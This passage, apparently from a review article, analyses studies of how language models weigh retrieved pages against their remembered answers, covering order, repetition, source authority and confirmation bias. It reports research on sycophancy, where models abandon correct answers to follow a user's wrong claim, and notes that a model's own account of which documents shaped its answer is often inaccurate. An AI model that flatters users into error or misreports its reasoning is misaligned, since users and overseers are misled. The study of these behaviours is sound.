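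| Model on PopQA | Memory answers, agreeing page first | Memory answers, dissenting page first | Factor for memory (m) | Factor for coming last (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | 1.62 | 1.04 |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | 1.28 | 2.03 |
| Llama2-7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | 1.55 | 3.11 |

For Llama2-7B and PaLM 2, page order mattered much more than memory. Averaged over both orders, Llama2-7B's ratio was 58%, only 8 points above an even split, while changing the order moved it by almost 50 points. GPT-4 clearly favoured the page that agreed with its memory, and order had almost no effect. ChatGPT slightly favoured the first page. The factor m covers everything that favours the agreeing page, including a well-founded prior, so it is an upper limit on bias only if the two pages are otherwise equally persuasive.

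Order effects also varied with the type of question. Llama2-7B strongly preferred the last page on PopQA, but on StrategyQA it chose the answer that matched its memory 84.0% of the time when the agreeing page came first and 86.2% when it came last. An experiment on PopQA-style questions that used only one order could have found that the model favored its memory or that it favored the dissenting page, depending on which page came last.

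Randomizing the order, as Xie and colleagues did in their main tests, removes this distortion from the average but does not help a user who sees only one answer. GPT-4's average ratio for one page on each side in random order also varies without explanation, from 65.4% in one of their tables to 61.9% in another, so differences of three or four points between models mean little.

How the evidence was divided also affected which answer ChatGPT chose. On StrategyQA, each side's evidence consists of several facts, which Xie and colleagues normally merged into one passage. When they split the facts on ChatGPT's preferred side into separate pieces, without changing the content on either side, ChatGPT switched to the other side's intact passage in 38.2% of cases.

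### A larger repetition in 2024

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CONFLICTBANK*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They took facts from Wikidata, an open database, and had Llama 3 70B write a supporting passage for each in the style of an encyclopedia, a book or a news report. They created conflicting passages in three ways, which they illustrate as follows with the fact that the actress Anne Hathaway won a Primetime Emmy.

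- In the misinformation version, a news report claims that she won the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, for a novel.
- In the temporal version, a passage says that she won the Hugo Award in April 2033.
- In the semantic version, the Hugo Award goes to a different Anne Hathaway, who is a writer.

Su and colleagues kept 553,117 questions after automatically checking that the passages supported their claims and contradicted one another. They tested twelve open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 families. Each model chose among the original answer, the conflicting answer, an unrelated answer and "uncertain".

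When given only a conflicting passage, every model had a memorization ratio below 50%. Su and colleagues report that every model was above 50% when given one passage on each side in random order, and they take this as confirmation of what Xie and colleagues had found.

The claim that models favour the agreeing passage is more dependable than any particular figure for how much they favour it. The discussion of the test with one passage on each side also gives ratios for Llama2-70B of 9.45% for misinformation, 7.77% for temporal conflicts and 3.73% for semantic conflicts. These ratios cannot come from that test if every model was above 50%.

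The design also makes it difficult to call the preference a bias. Su and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly both with and without the supporting passage, so the agreeing page was always the true one. An unbiased reader who already knew the answer should usually keep it. PopQA was a better test of bias because many of the closed-book answers were wrong.

Only the misinformation version is a clear factual conflict. A model has good reason to doubt a report of an award in 2033. In the semantic version, both passages could be true because they describe different people, and the question "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" could refer to either. When Su and colleagues added the relevant year or a description of the person to the question, Llama3-70B's ratio fell from 67.5% to 8.3%. Much of the apparent preference for memory may therefore have been a reasonable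 response to an incomplete question.

Order mattered here as well. When the conflicting passage came last, Llama2-7B's ratio was 56.4% and Llama2-70B's was 39.0%. Su and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were generally more willing to accept the conflicting passage, but in 2021 Longpre and colleagues had found that larger T5 models relied more on memory. Xie and colleagues also saw more resistance from larger models, but only when the dissenting passage had a crudely swapped name. Larger models may be better at noticing that such a passage makes no sense, in which case size would increase resistance only to bad evidence.

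### Newer models and shorter statements

The ratios from Xie and colleagues and from Su and colleagues are for models released by early 2024. Two works from 2026 examine related behaviour, but neither repeats the test with two full passages.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reuses PopQA questions and dissenting passages from Xie and colleagues' dataset. It gives five models a dissenting passage without an agreeing one, so it tests whether a model resists contradiction, not whether it favours passages that agree with it. It samples each model's answer five times before introducing the passage, which measures belief more carefully than a single closed-book answer would.

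Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, the newest from 2025. They used multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. Before each question, they inserted a one-sentence claim about the answer, attributed to a user, a document, or both. A typical claim was "The answer is bank, documents say."

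A single wrong claim often changed a correct answer. Models kept their correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and on whether the claim came from a user or a document. When a model had been wrong and the claim was right, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time. This agrees with the earlier finding that models readily follow a dissenting source when it is the only one. Documents also influenced most models more than users did.

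The prompts in which a user and a document disagreed are the closest parallel to the experiment by Xie and colleagues. One of the two claims gave the correct answer. The other gave the model's closed-book answer if that was wrong, and otherwise the model's most likely wrong answer. One claim therefore always agreed with the model's closed-book answer and the other contradicted it.

On average, these pairs of claims left the model's confidence in the correct answer almost unchanged. An unbiased reader would respond this way to two equally good sources, but the average could also hide a bias. If the model gave extra weight to agreeing claims, its confidence in the correct answer would rise when it had been right and fall when it had been wrong, and these changes could offset each other.

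Two of the models changed in accuracy when they read conflicting claims, so they did not always keep their closed-book answers. Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning, fell from 66.1% with no claims to 59.9% with conflicting claims. Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 54.1% to 59.6%.

Li and colleagues also estimated how much each source influenced whether a model answered correctly. For GPT-4o on the common-sense questions, the odds of a correct answer were about 70 times as high if the model had answered correctly without any claims, and about 11 times as high if a document contained a correct claim. The model's own knowledge had less influence when the claims were more natural and repeated details from the question. Across all the models, the factor by which that knowledge multiplied the odds on the common-sense questions fell from about 26 to 14.

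A factor of 70 shows that GPT-4o relied heavily on its prior knowledge, but it does not measure confirmation bias. Li and colleagues' equation adds the influence of the model's knowledge to the influence of each claim on a logarithmic scale, as Bayes' rule does with a prior and independent evidence. It gives a document's claim the same weight whether or not the claim matches the model's closed-book answer. Detecting confirmation bias would require another term that lets the weight depend on that match.

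## When dissenting pages are more numerous or more authoritative

A test with one equally good page on each side cannot show whether a model gives up its remembered answer when the evidence goes against it. That requires more dissenting pages than agreeing ones, or a dissenting page from a more reliable source. In the bridge example, an ordinary page changed the odds by a factor of 3. A page from a source that is right 90% of the time changes them by a factor of 9, so under Bayes' rule it should count as much as two independent ordinary pages. If an unbiased reader starts at 80% for 1931, then reads an ordinary page giving 1931 and such a page from the city archive giving 1932, the reader should finish at 57%, the same as after one ordinary page for 1931 and two for 1932.

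Researchers have mostly tested the number of dissenting pages separately from their authority. The main tests of number, from 2023 and 2024, include pages that agree with the model's memory. The tests of authority are newer and generally leave such pages out.

### One agreeing page against two dissenting ones

Xie and colleagues repeated their comparison with different numbers of pages on each side. To get more than one page per answer, they added human-written text supporting the true answer, such as a Wikipedia passage, and had a language model write any other pages needed to balance the sides.

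The table gives the memorization ratio for one agreeing page and two dissenting ones. The other columns, calculated from their results, start with one page on each side and show the factor by which a second dissenting page lowered the odds of a memory answer and the factor by which a second agreeing page raised them.

| Model | PopQA, one agreeing page against two | PopQA, effect of second dissenting page | PopQA, effect of second agreeing page | StrategyQA, one agreeing page against two | StrategyQA, effect of second dissenting page | StrategyQA, effect of second agreeing page |
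|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 30.0% | 1.8 | 8.3 | 26.8% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 50.3% | 1.9 | 5.3 | 46.0% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 7.0 | 1.8 | 52.9% | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 32.5% | 2.3 | 3.7 | 55.1% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 34.6% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 70.8% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama2-70B | 21.6% | 5.1 | 1.9 | 48.7% | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 29.5% | 2.0 | 3.5 | 86.1% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-33B | 49.5% | 1.1 | 6.7 | 52.0% | 1.0 | 1.3 |

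Every model gave its memory answer less often after a second dissenting page, on both sets of questions. On PopQA the average ratio fell from 54% to 33%, and only GPT-4 still chose its memory answer more often than the rival, though barely. On StrategyQA the average fell only from 65% to 55%, and five of the eight models stayed above 50%. Both the majority and the remembered answer influenced the models, and their relative influence varied by model and task. PaLM 2's 15.8% on PopQA is identical to its ratio with two dissenting pages and no agreeing one, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

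A model can be justified in keeping an outnumbered answer, but some of these models were not. Vicuna-7B answered 55% of the StrategyQA questions correctly from memory, so the prior odds for its answers averaged about 1.2 to 1. One extra dissenting page from a source that is right 60% of the time should have overturned a typical answer, yet Vicuna-7B kept 86% of its outnumbered answers. It also kept 45% of its answers when both pages dissented, so some of this looks like a general failure to use the pages.

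The factors in the table are a better test of unequal treatment, because the strength of the prior largely drops out of them. Take ChatGPT on PopQA. With one page on each side, the odds of a memory answer were 0.75. A second dissenting page lowered them to 0.43, while a second agreeing page raised them to 6.2. A reader who gave both pages the same weight would have changed the odds by the same factor in each direction, however strong its belief. (This is exact for a single question and approximate for an average over many.)

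By this measure, six of the eight models favoured pages that agreed with their memory on PopQA, some heavily. On StrategyQA, however, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave a second page about the same weight whether it agreed or disagreed.

At least part of the PopQA result can be explained without confirmation bias. The first agreeing page contained only what the model had recalled, so a second one, especially a Wikipedia passage, could be the first to add anything new. The second dissenting page had less to add because the first had already supported the rival answer. An unbiased reader might therefore also respond more to the second agreeing page than to the second dissenting one.

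The same explanation may account for a result that Xie and colleagues present as growing confirmation bias. When they increased the pages on each side from one to two, the average PopQA ratio rose from 54% to 64%, and ChatGPT's rose from 43% to 63%. Doubling both sides should leave an unbiased reader's odds unchanged if all the pages are equally informative. On StrategyQA, doubling the pages changed the ratios for ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about one percentage point or less.

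Extra pages changed the balance only if they addressed the question. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama2-7B one page on each side plus one, two or three irrelevant passages. ChatGPT's memorization ratio stayed at about 48%, and Llama2-7B's stayed between 64% and 68%. However, Llama2-7B gave more answers unrelated to either side, rising from 3% with one irrelevant passage to 13% with three.

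### Whether models hold on to wrong answers

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, also found that both the majority of passages and a model's memory influence its answers. They gave LLaMA2 7B sets of 5, 10 or 20 passages in which the ratio of true to false evidence ranged from 2:0 through 2:2 to 0:2. The model leaned towards the answer that more passages supported. In a separate test of eight models, including ChatGPT and members of the FLAN-T5, Baichuan2 and LLaMA2 families, they placed a passage supporting the model's own closed-book answer among the evidence. The models preferred that passage whether the answer was right or wrong, and larger models preferred it more strongly.

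Most usefully, Jin and colleagues separate right closed-book answers from wrong ones, which Xie and colleagues did not do in their ratios. They gave each model three dissenting passages and no agreeing one. The passages were false when the model had been right and true when it had been wrong, so ideally a model would keep more of its right answers than its wrong ones. FLAN-T5-XL, the smallest model, did so on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, keeping 7.2% of its right answers and 1.3% of its wrong ones. On the same questions, ChatGPT kept 18.1% of its right answers and 50.7% of its wrong ones. On trivia questions, its figures were 19.6% and 39.4%. Jin and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little competence to overestimate it.

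The scoring may exaggerate ChatGPT's failure to correct half of its wrong answers after reading three passages that all gave the correct one. ChatGPT gave long answers, and only 25.8% of its closed-book answers matched the reference answer exactly, although on average they contained 59.8% of its words. If exact matching decided which answers counted as wrong, some of the "wrong" answers were correct but longer, and repeating them was not a mistake. After reading the passages, ChatGPT gave answers that contained on average 62.6% of the words in the correct answer and 39.2% of the words in its earlier one. These add up to more than 100%, which also suggests that the earlier and correct answers overlapped. LLaMA2 13B, whose answers were less wordy, kept 8.5% of its right answers and 17.5% of its wrong ones, a much smaller difference than ChatGPT's but in the same direction.

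When the ten passages included equal numbers of true and false ones, all eight models kept more of their right answers than their wrong ones. ChatGPT kept 69.2% of its right answers and 51.8% of its wrong ones, and LLaMA2 13B kept 50.1% and 16.3%. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because the true passages supported the right answers, but often no passage supported a wrong one.

The newer models that Li and colleagues tested usually accepted a single correct claim after answering wrongly, so newer models do not generally persist in their errors.

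### Contested questions with many documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, built a dataset called GroupQA to imitate real searches, which return many pages, many of them weak. GPT-4o wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, on 95 topics. Naphade turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, searched Google for both, and took the most relevant paragraph from each result. Two language models labelled each document as supporting yes or no. Dropping questions without documents on both sides left 1,635 questions and 15,058 documents, or about nine per question, split almost evenly between yes and no. Three-quarters of the documents were labelled "weak", meaning that they offered few citations and little expert testimony. The models saw only the text, without web addresses or dates.

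Naphade first measured each model's probability of answering yes without documents, then compared its answers before and after reading them. The last two columns of the table come from about 200 questions on which every document opposed the model's original answer. He added these documents one at a time, up to ten.

| Model | Changed answer after the full mixed set | Changed answer, distinct opposing documents | Changed answer, paraphrases of one opposing document |
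|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 17.1% | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 21.5% | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.4% | 67.3% | 73.7% |

After reading the full mixed set of documents, the models kept 78% to 90% of their original answers. This does not show bias, because the documents split about evenly and gave the models little reason to change their answers. Their final answers agreed with the majority of documents 68% to 73% of the time. Without knowing how often their original answers agreed with the majority, it is impossible to tell how much of that agreement came from reading.

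Unanimous opposition was much more effective at changing models' answers. When a model changed its answer, it needed only 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents on average. But about a third of the answers stayed the same despite everything Naphade added. Most answers were therefore easy to change and a minority were very hard to change, a difference that an average such as the memorization ratio does not show.

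The order of the documents had a small effect. With one document on each side, Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5 percentage points more likely to keep its original answer if the document confirming it came first. All four models showed the same tendency. In 2023, Llama2-7B had strongly favoured the last page on PopQA, so the direction of the effect evidently depends on the model and the task.

Naphade also concludes that larger models are more rigid. He measures this with *plasticity*, the average absolute change in the probability of yes:

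plasticity = average of |P(yes | question, documents) − P(yes | question)|

Without the absolute value, a rise on one question would cancel a fall on another, and a model that shifted constantly could appear stable. Naphade reports a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.075 for DeepSeek-R1-8B, and describes the smaller model as about ten times as volatile.

These two figures do not appear to follow the definition. Llama's average probability of yes rose from 0.681 to 0.688, a difference of 0.007, and DeepSeek's rose from 0.551 to 0.629, a difference of 0.078. The reported plasticities are close to these differences, in which rises and falls cancel out. An average absolute change cannot be smaller than the change in the average, yet DeepSeek's reported 0.075 is smaller than 0.078. Llama's 0.0074 also seems too low, because the model changed 12.1% of its answers. Even if no other answer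 moved, those answers could have moved by an average of only about six percentage points.

A separate fit to ten Llama and Qwen models gives more plausible values:

plasticity ≈ 0.180 × (billions of parameters)^−0.097

This fit gives a movement of 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 0.12 for one with 70 billion, a reduction of about a third. The second figure is 16 times the one reported for Llama-3.1-70B. Size accounted for less than half of the variation between models. Larger models seem somewhat harder to move, but the tenfold difference is probably a calculation error. Some extra rigidity would also be reasonable in a larger model with more knowledge.

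Users can't always rely on a model's own account of which documents shaped its answer. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model picked the right one on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for random guessing among nine documents.

### Repetition in place of independent support

In all four models, several paraphrases of one document overturned more answers than several different documents did (last column of the GroupQA table). This is the most surprising result in the table, because a paraphrase adds almost no evidence and a careful reader should have responded more to the different documents. Naphade likens the result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it again.

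Part of this may be because the paraphrases had more chances to change the answer. An average question had only four or five real documents on each side, while GPT-4o-mini could produce as many paraphrases as Naphade asked for. The detailed results for Llama-3.1-70B fit this explanation, since distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, and paraphrases overtook them as the number grew. With about 200 questions, each percentage is uncertain by six or seven points either way, so the agreement between the four models is better evidence than any single gap.

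Repetition had less effect when the model started with one document supporting each side. Llama-3.1-70B then needed more added documents to change its answer, and distinct documents kept more of their effect than paraphrases did. Smaller models did not show this pattern consistently.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, isolated the effect of repetition more cleanly. They tested 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, using 373 fictional entities, such as people, places and organisations. For each entity, they made pairs of tables that differed in a single detail, such as a person's date of birth. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible tables. They showed the model both tables, had it choose between the two details, and averaged the results over both table orders.

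To measure the effect of a source, they compared the probability of an answer before and after attributing each table to someone. Since the wording of the tables stayed the same, any change came from the attribution. They then set a government agency against social media users, the most and least trusted kinds of source in their experiments, and gave the social media side extra support in three ways:

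- Two identical tables, attributed to two different users, moved the models towards the users' version by 33.9 percentage points on average.
- Two identical tables, both attributed to the same user, moved them by 30.0 points.
- One table, attributed to both users in its heading, moved them by only 6.2 points.

The models responded to how often the text appeared, and all 13 switched from the government's version to the users' version when it appeared twice. A second copy from the same user influenced them almost as much as a second user did, although only a second independent user adds new support. When the text appeared only once, a second user had hardly any effect.

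Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original preference. The models answered without reasoning first, and none was near the frontier in 2026. The best of the newer models that Shao and colleagues tested did discount copies, but only with the degree of copying stated in numbers, so it is unclear how well they would recognise copies in search results.

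When a model reads many pages, the repetition effect will reinforce an old error that the model also learned in training, but copies of a newer error may overturn a correct answer. An experimenter who counts pages without checking whether they are independent could therefore mistake a model's sensible refusal to side with the majority of pages for confirmation bias.

### Official sources, experts and users

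Schuster and colleagues also used their fictional tables to test which sources models prefer when each appears once. They invented the government agencies, newspapers, named individuals and social media users, so no model could have prior information about a particular publisher. All 13 models preferred information with a source to information without one. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, followed by named individuals and social media users, who ranked close together. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual.

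Models also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. A person's academic title, age or gender made little difference. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers usually matched their behaviour, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured one source when asked and the other in practice.

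These results show that source labels influence models, but not that an official page can overcome a remembered answer. Schuster and colleagues used fictional entities precisely because models can't have remembered facts about them. If the bridge and its opening date had been invented, the model would probably have favored a city archive over a blogger. For a real bridge whose date the model has learned, the archive would also have to overcome the model's prior, and the experiment does not show how often it would.

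In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested how models respond when sources of varying authority contradict what the models already know. The study covered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. They kept the wrong option the same but attributed it to the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a standard textbook, several agreeing experts or the result of a lookup tool.

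The credible outside sources swayed the models far more often than the user did, and the user had somewhat more influence than an unqualified third party. In another version, Shapira and colleagues described the source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user and a professor endorsed different wrong options, the models that changed their answers sided with the professor more often than with the user.

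Shapira and colleagues argue that much of language models' deference to users is ordinary updating on a claim in the prompt, except that the models give too much weight to a claim that has no support. Researchers usually explain this deference as an attempt to win approval. To test this, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how often the models followed the user.

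The models differed greatly in how readily they changed their answers. The following figures include questions that the models had first answered wrongly, on which the added sentence endorsed the correct option. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggested answer 78% of the time when it came from the user and 98% when it came from a credible source. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 21% and 27%. Attributing the claim to a credible source instead of the user multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 14 for Sonnet, but by only 1.4 for Opus. Opus resisted unsupported claims much better, but it also rejected many good corrections.

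That pattern resembles the stubbornness that Xie and colleagues found in GPT-4, but it does not establish confirmation bias. Opus might give little weight to any single sentence that offers no evidence, even one that agrees with its first answer. The experiment did not test this, because every added claim contradicted that answer.

Shapira and colleagues also looked for the cause inside two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to deference to users. The models then deferred to users less, while their general performance hardly changed. They also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, although the researchers had not used those cases to choose the weights. When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third were the same as before.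 In small models at least, resisting a user's mistake and resisting an authoritative correction seem to depend partly on the same weights. A developer who trains a model to resist users' mistakes could therefore unintentionally make it less responsive to dissenting pages.

### Belief, number and authority together

The claim that a model sticks to its memory even when dissenting pages are both more numerous and more authoritative involves three things: how strongly the model holds its answer, how many pages dissent, and how reliable those pages appear. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, come closest to testing it. They took facts that a model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, which most tests would count as equally well known, and separated them by how well the model knew related facts. For example, a model that knows who held an office in 2012 and also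 knows that person's career holds the first fact more securely than a model that knows it in isolation. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for about eight related questions.

Four models from the Qwen and OLMo families, each with about 30 billion parameters, were given wrong answers in two tests. In one, the answers came in messages from other AI agents. In the other, they came in a false passage attributed to a source of low, medium or high credibility, ranging from friends to academic papers. All four models lost less accuracy on the facts they held more securely. After wrong messages from other agents, the version of Qwen3-30B without extended reasoning lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the most secure facts and 28.8% on the least secure. After the false passages, it lost 14.6% and 24.3%, respectively.

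As more agents gave the wrong answer, Qwen3's accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on the secure facts and from 76% to 60% on the others. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that secure beliefs hold up better as more agents dissent. However, the odds of a correct answer fell by almost the same factor in both groups, 2.3 for secure facts and 2.1 for the rest, so dissent beyond the first messages carried about equal weight in each. Qwen3 stayed correct more often on the secure facts mainly because it started from a stronger position on them, which is how an unbiased reader with a strong prior should behave.

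Accuracy was also clearly higher when one agent gave the right answer against a wrong majority than when the majority was unanimous. This matches the large effect found in 2023 from adding one agreeing page, although one agreeing source should help an unbiased reader too.

More credible sources reduced accuracy more, particularly on the insecure facts. However, Xu and colleagues varied the number of agents and the credibility of the source in separate tests. They also used only facts that the models had right, so resistance was always the correct response.

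Two other 2026 studies vary different pairs of factors. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) varies the number of agreeing sources and authority, but not the model's prior belief, across 2,304 versions of a business decision. The source under study has zero to three allies, and the prompt presents one adviser as either a senior partner or a peer. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) varies authority and the truth of the claim, which is only a rough stand-in for what a particular model believes. It attaches real or invented citations to about 110,000 true and false claims, with the invented ones spread over four levels of prestige. It tests, among other things, whether an impressive citation can make a model deny a fact, but each prompt contains only one citation.

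None of these experiments varies belief, number and authority together, so the claim about authoritative dissent rests on indirect evidence. Models from 2023 did keep many remembered answers even when dissenting pages outnumbered supporting ones. Credible sources strongly influence some newer models but have little effect on others. An experimenter could use pages about real subjects to test separately whether an official page loses some of its authority because it contradicts a model's memory. For example, an archive's page would give 1931 in one version and 1932 in the other. Each version would appear alongside one, two or three independent pages from ordinary sources, and the model's closed-book confidence would range from weak to strong across the questions. If the archive raised the odds of the model giving its date by a factor of 9 when it agreed with the model's memory but only 3 when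 it dissented, the model would be giving the archive less weight because it contradicted the model's memory.

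## Other explanations for the same preference

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the pages differed in whether they agreed with the model's memory, who wrote them, how believable their claims were, and how directly they addressed the question. Any of the last three differences could lead a model to choose the agreeing page without giving it extra weight for agreeing.

### Text written by a language model

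Each model that Xie and colleagues tested wrote its own agreeing pages, while ChatGPT wrote the dissenting pages for all of them. A model might therefore have preferred the agreeing page because of its wording rather than its answer.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, studied a related preference in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. For each question, they used two passages of about 100 words, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. The model being tested first answered from each passage alone. They kept only the questions on which each answer appeared in its passage and exactly one of the two answers was correct, then gave the model both passages together.

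When the Wikipedia passage was the correct one, the models gave the right answer only 15% to 22% of the time after reading both. GPT-4 scored 18% on questions from real searches and 19% on trivia questions. When the generated passage was the correct one, it scored 91% and 95%.

To test whether memory was responsible, Tan and colleagues kept only the questions on which the model's closed-book answer differed from the answers in both passages, so that neither passage was memory-consistent. On search questions that the Wikipedia passage answered correctly, GPT-3.5 gave the answer from its own generated passage 67.8% of the time, the Wikipedia answer 12.9% and its closed-book answer 0.9%. Among responses that matched one of the two passages, 84% matched the generated one, compared with 83% before the filter. For Llama2-13B, the share was 79% after the filter and 80% before.

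Tan and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias is not the main cause of the preference for generated text, and their results support this. But the results do not refute confirmation bias in general, because the filter removed every question with an agreeing page, so the bias could not have affected the results. The experiment shows that something other than agreement can produce a stronger preference than any that Xie and colleagues found on PopQA with one page on each side. An experimenter who paired a generated agreeing page with a dissenting page from the web could easily mistake one effect for the other.

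The filter may also miss answers that a model holds in memory but did not give in the closed-book test. Writing a passage before answering resembles the reasoning that helped models recall facts in the work of Calderon and colleagues, so a model's own passage may contain such an answer. Passages from a different model largely avoid this problem, and GPT-3.5 still favored Llama2-13B's passages 81% of the time after the filter.

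In the two-page test by Xie and colleagues, language models wrote both pages, so authorship could have affected the results only if models prefer their own writing. On the filtered questions of Tan and colleagues, models favored generated text about 1 to 10 percentage points more often when they had written it themselves. This is a rough estimate, because the questions differed between pairs of models. GPT-4's memorization ratio on PopQA was 15 points above an even split, so a preference for its own writing might explain part of the excess. ChatGPT, which wrote both of its pages, showed no preference for memory on PopQA. This fits the authorship explanation, but Vicuna-7B also showed no such preference, although it had written only one of its pages.

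An experimenter could separate the effect of authorship from confirmation bias by having two writers each produce one page that agrees with the model's memory and one that contradicts it, then testing all four pairings. A preference due to authorship would favour one writer's pages whatever they claimed, while confirmation bias would favour the agreeing page whoever wrote it.

### Claims that deserve rejection

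Some of the false passages that Xie and colleagues used to contradict the model's answers were absurd. One claimed that Néma, a town in Mauritania, was the capital of the Kingdom of France and had a royal palace. A reader can reject this without being biased. The contradicting passage was false only when the model's original answer was right, so the absurd claims appeared only on questions the model had already answered correctly.

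Comparing right and wrong closed-book answers should help separate good judgement from bias, but the existing comparisons are limited. With Jin and colleagues' mixed sets of passages, models kept more of their right answers than their wrong ones, as expected from good judgement, but often no page supported the wrong answers. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) has a similar limitation. Confirming evidence made models more accurate, while conflicting evidence had no significant effect on their confidence. However, the conflicting evidence did not lead to the correct answer, so the models had good reason not to follow it.

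Implausibility can't be the whole explanation, because models accept implausible claims when they read nothing else. ChatGPT gave up almost all its answers on PopQA when both pages contradicted them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found the same in newer models. The study used 450 PopQA questions and a one-sentence claim that named a randomly chosen alternative answer of the right type. GPT-5.5 followed the claim 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. When the conversation already contained the model's own answer, these rates fell to 84.0% and 85.1%.

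However, a model can follow a claim in a prompt without judging it likely to be true. In another of Jeripity Venkata's tests, models gave the document's answer nearly 100% of the time when told to rely only on the document, and 6% to 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A test with a single page therefore partly measures how a model interprets the task. When two pages give different answers, an instruction to use the text doesn't determine which answer to give. The model has to choose on some other basis, and plausibility is a sensible one.

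Some current models seem to favour the more expected answer over the better-supported one. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, built sets of logical constraints that could not all be true. One solution satisfied the most constraints, while another satisfied fewer but fitted expected biology better. When given the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol found the best-supported solution in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 96%. When Zeevi and colleagues rewrote the constraints as reports from different laboratories, Opus often chose the biologically expected solution instead. Sol was less sensitive to the change.

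This is closer to confirmation bias than rejecting Néma is, because the better-supported answer was not absurd. But a scientist might reasonably let established biology outweigh one or two extra laboratory reports. The result shows that background knowledge affected the answer, but it doesn't show that Opus gave an agreeing report more weight than a dissenting one.

To separate bias from plausibility, an experimenter could use the model's own second most likely answer as the rival and compare the changes in odds. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) expresses such a change as a weight of evidence:

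w = logit(p after) − logit(p before), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

For the bridge, p is the probability of 1931. An ordinary page that gives 1931 should have a weight of +1.1, and one that gives 1932 a weight of −1.1, whatever the model's starting probability. That probability already reflects how implausible an answer is, so implausibility can't explain a difference in the size of the two weights. This reasoning holds only if the pages' details are equally credible. For example, a passage that describes a royal palace in Néma gives the reader another reason for doubt.

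### Pages that repeat the question

A page can also be persuasive because its wording closely matches the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on contested questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave a model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", in both orders, and told it to use only the text. A paragraph's *win rate* was the share of its pairings in which the model gave its answer. The Llama 2 version of the dataset had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

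The tests covered three open models plus GPT-4 and Claude Instant, all from 2023. In every model except GPT-4, paragraphs closer in content to the question had clearly higher win rates. Readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference.

Wan and colleagues then edited the paragraphs that supported "yes". Adding a first line that repeated the question and said the text was about it substantially raised the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, which barely changed relevance or style.

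The experiment did not measure what the models believed beforehand, so it cannot show how relevance compares with memory. But its data had equal numbers of persuasive and unpersuasive paragraphs for each answer to a question, so a model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no" should not have produced the correlation with relevance.

Relevance probably explains much of what Tan and colleagues found. Even on trivia questions that Wikipedia had right, the generated passages had about twice as much word overlap with the question as the Wikipedia passages did (0.37 compared with 0.18). The models preferred the generated passage more strongly when this gap was wider.

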